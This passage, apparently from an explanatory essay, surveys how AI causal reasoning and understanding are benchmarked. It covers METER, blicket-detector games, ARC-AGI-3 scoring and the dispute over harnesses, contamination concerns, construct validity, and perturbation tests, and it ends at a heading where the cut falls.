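*RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) alters questions more thoroughly. It turns a problem into a short computer program, changes the program, runs it to get the new answer, and translates the changed program back into words. The questions have three levels, modelled on Pearl's ladder. The first is the original question, the second changes the numbers or adds irrelevant details, and the third adds an assumption that contradicts something stated earlier, for example that a woman had baked with a different number of eggs. Models scored lower on the altered versions, including those of CLadder questions. But the third level is counterfactual mainly in its wording, because revising a number in an arithmetic problem takes little knowledge of causes.

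### Causes in ordinary prose

METER, a benchmark by Li and colleagues (a different group from the one that paired the car-wash questions), uses 4,145 short passages of ordinary text. Each passage has three questions, each with five possible answers. In their example, a blocked artery has reduced the blood supply to a patient's heart. The questions ask what caused the reduced supply, what would happen if doctors performed a procedure to open the artery, and whether there would have been less damage if they had found the blockage at the first examination.

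| | Cause in the text | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

Five undergraduates with a background in language processing answered the questions on 100 of the passages for the human baseline. The gap of about 18 points on counterfactuals is too big to be chance. Harder text can't explain the decline from left to right either, because all three questions are asked about the same passage.

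The decline still doesn't show that models reason less well at higher levels of Pearl's ladder. At METER's first level, test-takers identify a cause that the passage states or implies, which is closer to reading comprehension than to association. They can often find the answer in the text at that level, but have to infer it at the other two.

The wrong answers also suggest that METER partly measures something other than causal reasoning. About half of Gemini 3 Flash's mistakes on interventions and counterfactuals were choices that the passage didn't support. Such an answer can be medically reasonable and still be wrong, because METER requires test-takers to rely on the passage alone. Li and colleagues also kept only causes and effects that three language models, including GPT-5, did not link without the passage. This stops models from answering from memory, but it also selects cases where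 their general knowledge doesn't help. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and answers, and people then edited them.

Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score rose to 77.5% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Both models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Puzzles that nobody can memorize

CausalARC, which Jacqueline Maasch, John Kalantari and Kia Khezeli introduced in 2025, combines causal models with puzzles in the style of ARC. A similar question about the bar puzzle in the previous section might be, "What would the output have been if the blue bar had been the longest?" Clarke and colleagues report that the designers chose randomly sampled tasks so that models couldn't memorize them, partly out of concern about leaked benchmarks. During their tests, OpenAI's o4-mini had produced text in the style of CLadder unprompted, which suggests that it had trained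 on CLadder questions.

Random sampling prevents a model from memorizing particular items, but CLadder also sampled its questions at random, and its program still left patterns that a random forest could learn. A puzzle generator can have regularities of its own, such as a rule that changes the output in most counterfactual versions. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the generator and all its output secret, or training a simple model on the public examples and reporting its score next to those of the language models. The second option takes little compute and would be worth trying on CausalARC before anyone reads a high score as causal understanding. Neither measure would show whether a system can discover causes by experiment, because in all these tests someone else has chosen what the test-taker sees.

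## Tests in which the system must learn by acting

Someone facing an unfamiliar machine has to decide for herself what to try first, what the result rules out and when she knows enough to stop. CLadder questions don't test any of this. Acting also gives better evidence than watching. If she flips a switch and a light comes on, she has carried out what Pearl calls an intervention, and no hidden common cause can explain both her decision and the light.

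### The blicket detector

Developmental psychologists have a simple test of this kind for young children. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, traces it to work by Alison Gopnik and David Sobel in 2000. Their machine, the *blicket detector*, lights up or plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Blickets look like any other object, so the only way to find them is to see what the machine does. Experimenters generally use one of two rules. Under the "any" rule, one blicket is enough to turn the machine on. Under the "all" rule, every blicket has to be on it at once.

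Suppose a child has three blocks, A, B and C, and knows that two of them are blickets. There are three possible pairs and two possible rules, which makes six possibilities.

1. She puts A on the machine and nothing happens. Under the "any" rule, A can't be a blicket. Four possibilities remain.
2. She adds B and the light comes on. Either B and C are blickets under the "any" rule, or A and B are blickets under the "all" rule.
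3. She takes A off. If the light stays on, the first answer is right, and if it goes out, the second is.

If she had tried only one block at a time, the light would never have come on under the "all" rule, and she could not have found out which two blocks were blickets. Putting all three on at once would not have helped either, because the light then comes on in all six cases.

If the remaining possibilities are equally likely, the information she gains from a test, in bits, is

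log₂(possibilities before) − log₂(possibilities after)

Her three tests are worth 0.58, 1 and 1 bits. A good experimenter picks the test with the highest expected gain.

### What language models do with it

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns the test into a text game. At each step, for up to 32 steps, a model can put one object on the machine or take one off. It then must identify which objects are blickets. There are four or eight objects, and two are blickets, but the model isn't given the number of blickets. With eight objects, there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations of blickets and rules. Each result can at best halve that number, so even a perfect experimenter needs about nine observations.

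A program that always took the most informative step found every blicket under both rules. The language models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under the "all" rule than under the "any" rule. GPT-4o explored most efficiently, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 sometimes explored less efficiently than a program that acted at random.

A model could fail by choosing poor tests or by misreading the results. To separate the two, GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models the observations that the perfect program had collected. Every model improved under the "all" rule, so poor exploration had been part of the problem. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to full marks, and GPT-4o still did worse under the "all" rule, even with evidence that settled the question. A different model had explored best, so a written test that supplied the evidence would have given DeepSeek-R1 an excellent score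 without revealing its weakness in exploring.

The researchers also compared the models with people, using an earlier experiment with three objects. Participants first saw evidence that supported one of the rules, then ambiguous evidence about new objects on the same machine. Four-year-olds applied the "all" rule when the earlier evidence supported it. Adults tended to assume the "any" rule even then, and most of the models answered like the adults. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that the models learned the habit from text written by adults. The habit may be reasonable outside the laboratory, where most switches work without the help of others.

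The resemblance may hold only when adults can watch but not act. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), adults did much better on "all" rules when they chose their own tests. Language models did not consistently benefit from choosing, and they still trailed the best human explorers on these rules.

The comparison with children's exploration is less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues found that models explored less under the "any" rule. They contrast this with *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022), in which 85 children averaged about 12.4 actions under either rule. But half of those children had heard about the two rules beforehand. The other half averaged 9.0 actions under the "any" rule and 12.2 under the "all" rule, so they also explored less under the "any" rule. Individual children varied so much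 that this difference could be chance, but it makes the contrast with the models doubtful.

GX-Chen and colleagues also had a model list many hypotheses, treat them as equally likely, and choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses on the list, the gap between the two rules disappeared. This suggests that the models could use evidence for an "all" rule once they had considered one, much as Gick and Holyoak's students could use the fortress story after a hint. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies a related problem, confirmation bias, in which a model keeps running tests that it expects to fit its current guess. In its experiments, models alternate between guessing and testing for 45 turns.

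The models in GX-Chen and colleagues' study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The test is also very tidy, since the machine always works and only the objects on it affect it. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built games with the complications that scientists face, including hidden confounders, measurement errors and selection bias, which arises when the observed cases are unrepresentative.

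### Games without instructions

Unlike the blicket game, ARC-AGI-3 also requires the player to work out the goal. The ARC Prize foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. It consists of 135 small video games, of which 25 are public demonstrations, 55 are semi-private and 55 are private. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. A player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can select a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

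ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30 Day Learnings* describes a public game in which the player moves around a map, transforms a symbol in various ways until it matches an object, and then brings it to that object. New players aren't told that the symbol matters, that it can change or that anything has to match. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

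The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how the benchmark's designers checked that its games differed enough from each other. They looked for a single program that could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If they found one, the games were probably too similar. This check applies Chollet's idea that two tasks are close when the solution to one shortens the solution to the other.

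Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means only that every game met this standard, as with ARC-AGI-2.

### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a player takes, including those spent exploring. Thinking is free. For each level, the testers who completed it are ranked by their number of actions, and the middle one sets the human baseline, *h*. (With an even number, it is the slower of the middle two.) If the model completes the level in *a* actions, its score for that level in the April 2026 revision of the paper is

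*S* = [min(1.15, *h*/*a*)]²

A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 actions scores 1%. Squaring the ratio is meant to penalize trial and error more heavily. Capping the ratio at 1.15 stops one very fast level from dominating the result, but the formula allows a level score of up to 1.15² = 132%, while the text gives a maximum of 115%.

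Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. If a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15 = 47%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so speed on early levels can't make up for missing a later one. The total score is the average over all games.

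The same total can therefore describe very different performances. A model would score 7.8% if it finished every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline, or if it played 7.8% of the games perfectly and scored zero on the rest.

ARC Prize also stops a model once it has taken five times the human median number of actions on a level, because the games are expensive to run. According to the paper, this has a negligible effect on scores, since a solution that slow would earn at most about 4%. That is true for the level itself, but if the cut-off ends the game, as the wording suggests, a model that starts slowly also loses its chance at the later levels, which count for most of the score.

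### From under 1% to nearly 100%

The scores below are for the semi-private games.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | 99.9% |

Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four frontier models that ARC Prize tested at release. Two later models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at "high" reasoning effort because it did not have time to test the maximum, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

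Squaring makes the rise in scores look steeper. If each model had been equally efficient on every level, scores of 7.8%, 30.2% and 62.7% would correspond to 28%, 55% and 79% of human efficiency. The rise since March is still very large without squaring.

### What the harness lets a model remember

Astra's two scores come from the same model playing the same games with different harnesses. OpenAI had started an argument about harnesses a few weeks earlier.

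ARC Prize originally wanted as little software around the model (a "harness") as possible, because it believed a generally intelligent system shouldn't need help designed for the task. It also had evidence that such help can make scores misleading. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another public game, but on yet another, the model scored 0% with or without it. A specially built harness can therefore contain much of the solution to some games and not help with others.

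OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the official harness handicapped the model. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had only its past moves and some brief notes, and had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

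OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the reasoning and replacing the deletion of old material with *compaction*, in which the model continues from a summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48% on this scale. An average well below 100% is expected, because testers earn nothing for a level they give up on, and half of those who finish are no faster than the baseline.

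The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, compares scores from different sets of games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize made harder on purpose. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held with OpenAI's settings, it would score about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5's 30.2%.

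Chollet accepted most of OpenAI's argument. In his reply, according to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that comparisons would be less equal if each company's model ran with different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

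ARC Prize then tested Astra with both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between steps and uses compaction. ARC Prize gives scores at several levels of reasoning effort in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
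|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning raised the score by 24 points. With the Provider Adapter, it made almost no difference. This fits OpenAI's explanation that much of the effort had gone into recovering what the model had already worked out. (More effort per move also made the test cheaper, because Astra needed fewer moves. The Standard run cost about $48,000 at medium effort and $26,000 at the maximum.)

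The better harness depends on what one wants to know. The Provider Adapter is closer both to how people use the model and to the conditions that produced the human baseline, since the human testers remembered what they had just been thinking. A common harness is more useful for ranking models from different companies, although it will favour models that write good notes. It would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference between Astra's 99.9% and Opus 5's 30.2% to the models.

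### The rules Astra wrote down

ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and links this to how Astra kept track of the games. Astra wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a compact notation for recording the state of play and planning moves. In the symbol game, a rule might be that crossing a certain tile turns the symbol by 90 degrees. Opus 5 did something similar in July, when it translated some games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

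Written rules are useful evidence because a tester can check them against the game. A model that states the rule for a tile before reaching it has made a prediction, and a correct prediction is less likely to be luck than a single winning move. With the Standard harness, the notes also carry the model's conclusions from one move to the next. But a few striking examples don't show how often the rules were right. Beger and colleagues graded the rules for a whole set of ConceptARC puzzles, and it would be worth doing the same here.

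### Whether the gains are general

Among the models that have led the benchmark, Opus 5 was the first whose developers had plenty of time to prepare for it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. Nobody has shown that Anthropic trained on games like those in the benchmark, but it could have done so without the secret ones, by producing thousands of similar games and rewarding a model for exploring them well.

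The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that something like this had already happened with the earlier ARC puzzles, by accident or on purpose. While solving one of them, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The model must have learned in training which colour goes with each number.

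One way to check whether a system was prepared narrowly for one set of games is to test it on others. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought training on data specific to the genre would produce this pattern, though the results don't establish what data Anthropic used.

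The Decoder reports that Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize disagreed. He argued that one bad game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games while losing badly overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. They therefore agree that some of the gain is general but disagree about how much.

The sizes of the two improvements can't show whether a model was prepared for games like those in ARC-AGI-3. That test squares a player's efficiency, which turns a moderate change in skill into a large change in score, so a smaller rise on a test with different scoring could reflect the same change in skill. The tie between Opus 5 and Fable 5 on Witness is more informative because it doesn't depend on the scale in the same way. Fable-class models scored around 20% on ARC-AGI-3, well behind Opus 5,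 but Opus 5 had no lead on Witness. This is weak evidence that Opus 5 was prepared for games like those in ARC-AGI-3, and it doesn't address whether Astra was.

Opus 5 did better on a smaller private test. James (2026), in *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, describes a text adventure he wrote, with ten rooms, three keys and a crank in one room that rotates another. Opus 5 escaped in 76 turns, while perfect play takes 48. According to his post *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, the model formed three wrong hypotheses about a magnifying glass, wasted seven turns, and put down the lantern it needed for the puzzle before going back for it. By ARC's formula, 76 turns would score (48/76)² = 40%, but perfect play is a much harsher standard than a person's first attempt. The model could revise a wrong idea in a game it hadn't trained on, but this was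 one run of one game, and text adventures are an old genre with many published solutions.

The ARC Prize 2026 contest could provide better evidence about preparation, because entrants must publish their solutions to receive any money. Other researchers can then check how much a winning program relies on knowledge of the format, which they can't do with a company's model. The contest has a track for ARC-AGI-3 and a final one for ARC-AGI-2, with $2 million in total prizes.

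### Questions about a world after exploring it

Even a player who wins efficiently may have learned only what winning required. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, designed a test of what else the player has learned. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds. The player first explores one without any score or goal, and can restart it as often as it likes. When it decides that it is ready, it faces one of three tasks:

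- In *masked-frame prediction*, it sees a partly hidden sequence of events and has to fill in the missing part of the last picture.
- In *change detection*, the rules of the world change at some point, and it has to report the first moment at which events depart from what the old rules would have produced.
- In *planning*, it has to find a series of actions that brings the world into a given state.

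A test could use a grid in which clicking on a cloud releases water that runs downhill. For the first task, the tester might cover a valley and ask what is in it. For the second, the tester might change the rules so that water passes through stones. Someone who had never seen water meet a stone would have nothing to compare this with, however skilled they were at filling a bucket.

Warrier and colleagues define the procedure as a function

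τ(*M*, ξ) = (*M*′, *R*, *H*)

*M* is the world the player explored, and ξ is a randomly chosen detail, such as which cells to cover. τ uses these to produce an altered world *M*′, a scoring rule *R* and a number of steps *H*. The score depends only on what the player does in *M*′, so testers can compare people and models without examining how either works internally or asking them to describe the rules.

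Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five frontier models on the 129 tasks in AutumnBench, and people did much better. They attribute the gap to how the models explored and how they revised their beliefs, the same two weaknesses that GX-Chen and colleagues separated in the blicket game. The exploration isn't entirely free, because players know in advance which type of task is coming. Someone who expects to spot a change will probably explore more widely than someone who expects to plan a route. The study first appeared in October 2025, before the rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3, so the gap may have narrowed. Running Astra on AutumnBench would help show whether the rules Astra writes cover only what it needs to win a game, or enough of the game to notice when something has changed.

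## Why a score can overstate or understate an ability

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 37 points only because the harnesses differed. Inferring an ability from a score takes several steps, and at each step something other than the ability can raise or lower the result. Suppose a model answers 176 of the 200 kitchen problems correctly, or 88%, and its developer announces that the model understands causes.

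| Step in the argument | Why the score may be too high | Why it may be too low |
|---|---|---|
| 88% is the model's usual rate on these problems | A lucky run, or the best of several | Answers in a form the program can't read, or cut off by a length limit |
| It would do as well on other problems of this kind | Contamination, or unusually easy problems | Wrong answer keys, or problems with no solution |
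| It succeeds by understanding causes | A shortcut | Demands unrelated to causes, such as reading a blurred picture |
| It can use that understanding elsewhere | Long practice with this format | An unfamiliar format |

Chance alone gives the 88% score a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. The number of steps that need defending depends on the claim. Hu (2026), in *AI Model Evaluation*, notes that the goals of testing range from measuring performance on a concrete task, such as sorting spam, to finding evidence for a high-level mental capacity. A developer who only wants a filter to sort spam needs to defend just the first two steps, while someone who claims a system has causal understanding has to defend all four.

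### What benchmark papers leave out

Bean and colleagues checked how well researchers defend these steps. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search and a screening by GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522 papers, and 29 experts then read those and kept 445.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from readily available data. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty or ran a statistical test when comparing scores. The percentages are approximate, since pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

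Their eight recommendations follow the life of a benchmark:

1. Define the ability, including what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure that ability and nothing else, for example by testing separately whether models can produce the required answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. State the weaknesses of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
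7. Study the wrong answers.
8. Explain why the score is evidence of the ability.

AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, is an example of the third. Its problems use numbers that suit mental arithmetic, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model handles numbers that are harder to calculate with.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K. They suggest adding secret items and a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics and object only when people treat the result as evidence of "logical reasoning". That seems the right way to use the list, because somebody could still claim too much for a benchmark that satisfied all eight points.

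### Checking a test against other tests

The last recommendation is the hardest to carry out, because it presupposes some idea of what the ability is. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, takes one from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. In 1955 they proposed that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a web of expected relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called this web a *nomological network*. Freiesleben turns the idea into four steps:

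1. Before writing any items, list the narrow tasks that make up the ability and say how the ability should relate to others. CHC theory, for instance, links reasoning to working memory.
2. Build a benchmark for each task. Check that its items are representative, that its scores agree with those of an independent benchmark for the same task, and that they predict whatever they are supposed to predict.
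3. Combine the task scores into a score for the ability and correlate it with other abilities across many models. It should correlate with the ones the theory connects it to (*convergent* evidence) and not with the ones the theory keeps apart (*discriminant* evidence).
4. If the correlations conflict with the theory, revise the tests or the theory.

Researchers disagree about what makes a test valid. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for language models, because researchers have so far traced mainly narrow behaviours to particular internal parts. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead judge validity by whether the evidence supports each inference from a score, an approach similar to the one in the table above. Freiesleben objects that this gives little help in defining the ability,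 though he accepts that the accounts can complement each other.

The fourth step has no rule for deciding what to revise. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is less mature than the psychological theory. But the theory describes people, and he concedes that reasoning may relate differently to other abilities in a machine.

A more practical difficulty is that almost everything correlates among language models, because large models do better at nearly everything. Suppose a common-sense test correlates at 0.80 with a causal test, as the theory predicts, and at 0.75 with a spelling test, which the theory says is unrelated. Suppose also that all three correlate at 0.85 with model size. The correlation between tests *x* and *y* with size *z* held constant is

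*r*ₓᵧ.𝓏 = (*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏 × *r*ᵧ𝓏) / √[(1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²)]

This gives 0.28 for the causal test and 0.10 for spelling. Most of the agreement disappears, and telling 0.28 from 0.10 would take hundreds of models. Gevers and Daelemans had this problem with their 23 models. Kearns suggests that many flawed benchmarks of one ability can together give a good estimate, since their errors should average out. Averaging reduces independent errors, such as wrong answer keys, but not an error the benchmarks share, such as training data full of similar questions.

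Correlations are therefore a useful but slow way to check a test. Researchers can test a particular rival explanation for the scores more quickly with experiments that change the items.

### Hiding part of the question

A *partial-input baseline* is the score a system gets when part of the question is missing. If the missing part was essential, the score should fall to chance.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, examined a popular test in which the solver reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A simple classifier that received only the second sentence was correct about 67% of the time, twice the rate of guessing. Paid workers had written the second sentences, and the classifier had learned their habits, such as often using words like "nobody" when asked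 for a contradiction.

A high baseline score on partial questions proves that a shortcut exists, but a given model may not use it. A shortcut may also exist when the baseline is low, because some patterns, such as the number of words two sentences share, appear only when both parts of the question are present. In the CLadder critique, five frontier models beat chance on questions with the essential numbers missing, though sensible guessing could account for some of their success.

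### Changing the names, numbers and wording

A *perturbation test* leaves the question complete and changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of multiple-choice answers. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* reports a study of 11 language models in which changing that order affected performance.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), from Apple, is the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 questions that could be solved by the same steps as the originals. Most of the 25 models they tested did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names. The researchers took these results as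 a sign of contamination, and of models matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

They also cited the variation in scores between sets, which was more than 12 points for one model and about 15 for another. But chance alone would produce that much variation. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the highest and lowest scores across 50 sets will typically differ by about 18 points.

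*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalysed the experiment with methods that account for differences in difficulty between questions. The drop in scores from the original questions to the new versions was statistically significant for only 8 of 20 models. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers similar, and this partly or fully explained the drop in several cases. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns.

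Adding an irrelevant clause to the questions had a much bigger effect, lowering scores by up to 65%. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. How many does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. Giving a model eight worked versions of the same question without the clause usually didn't help.

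Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. But Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, found that successive layers of Llama 3.3 70B seem to remove the story, plan the operations, insert the numbers and then calculate. The irrelevant clause disrupts the planning. When Qu and Gomes amplified the components that push against the wrong plan, without any retraining, about half of the failures became correct answers, so the model did not simply lack the method. The evidence comes mainly from this 2024 model, with replications on two smaller ones. Qu and Gomes wrote the irrelevant clauses themselves because the original set was never released.

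Newer models resist these changes better, but not uniformly. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 questions, and only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed under distracting text. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of AIME problems in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while two open-weight models lost 47% and 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, which the paper calls an anomaly. A model can lose that much because it reasons badly or because it mishandles the altered text, and the average doesn't show which.

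Spelling mistakes in a question can still lower a model's score. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard slips lowered GPT-5.4's score from 95% to 79% on PIQA and from 83% to 77% on HellaSwag. Across four benchmarks, its score fell by about 9 points on average, and by nearly 15 when it reasoned before answering. With 100 questions per benchmark, the PIQA drop is too large to be due to chance. But the two methods offered in a PIQA question may differ by a single word, and a slip in that word can remove information that a person would also need.

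### Changing the rules

Rewording keeps the right answer the same. A stricter control changes a rule, so that a habit from training leads to a wrong answer. Zhaofeng Wu, Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this for 11 tasks, including programming, chess and music. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base nine, where the digits stop at 8. (7 + 2 makes one nine and no units, and 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 makes nine nines.)

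GPT-4 was nearly always right when adding in base 10 and much less reliable in base 9. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rarely used. Someone applying the general principle of carrying would find all four about equally hard, so the difference suggests that GPT-4 relied partly on practice with particular bases. The researchers also checked whether models understood the new rule, for instance by asking which number follows a given one. Without that check, a failure might mean only that the model had misread the instructions.

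The experiment shows that GPT-4's skill depended partly on familiar conditions, though it usually stayed above chance in unfamiliar ones. People are also slower in base nine. Lewis and Mitchell's invented alphabets are the same kind of control, and GPT-5.2's trouble with ARC puzzles written in symbols suggests that some of the weakness remained after GPT-4. But recent models can follow the rules of a language invented for the test, so the weakness is now a matter of degree.

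### Explaining an idea and using it

A student who can define a rhyme scheme and answer a few questions about it can usually use it too. Exams rely on this, and they can be short because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways and examiners know which questions reveal those misunderstandings. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) argue that the same questions are much weaker evidence that a model understands something if it can misunderstand in ways no person would. They call this false appearance of understanding "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

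"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples, write one of its own, or edit one to fit. The reported failure rates were 55% for recognising and 40% each for writing and editing. The models got a little over a quarter of the recognition questions wrong, but the paper doubles the error rate on these yes-or-no questions so that guessing counts as 100% failure.

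This is still a large gap, so a fluent definition is poor evidence of the ability to apply the concept. Whether the failures are inhuman is less clear, since many people who can define a sonnet would make mistakes writing one. The nearest comparison among 2026 models is the PotARCin benchmark, where ordinary unreliability seemed to cause most failures to use one rule in several ways. Such unreliability would also explain some of the gap here.

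### Competence and performance

The controls so far detect scores that are too high. To explain scores that are too low, psychologists distinguish *competence*, what someone knows or can do in principle, from *performance*, what they do on a particular occasion. Infants under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know hidden objects still exist. Later researchers suggested that these infants do know, but forget the toy or can't yet coordinate the movements needed to reach it.

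*Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines. When a network labels a meaningless pattern as a familiar object, the error can make its vision look more different from a person's than it is, because the network has to choose one of its labels, while a person can say "that's just noise". In experiments by Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou, people who had to guess the machine's label did far better than chance. Firestone recommends giving people and machines the same constraints before concluding that they differ in kind.

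Hu and Frank (2024) measured how scores change when a task demands more than the ability being tested. A tester can ask a model which of "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table" is grammatical, or can check which one the model finds more probable. Only the question requires the model to understand the word "grammatical" and answer in the right form. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts that several fairly small models could tell such sentences apart when tested by probability but did badly when asked. Hu and Frank found similar gaps for analogies and other tasks, and the gaps were widest for the smallest models. Comparing a small model with a large one can therefore exaggerate the difference in the ability being tested.

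Removing task demands can also make a score overstate an ability. The probability a model assigns to an answer partly reflects how common its phrasing is, so models could score well on HellaSwag by choosing endings that merely read well. A tester who keeps simplifying a task until a model passes will also nearly always find some competence. The easier version must still be one that a system without the ability would fail.

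### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

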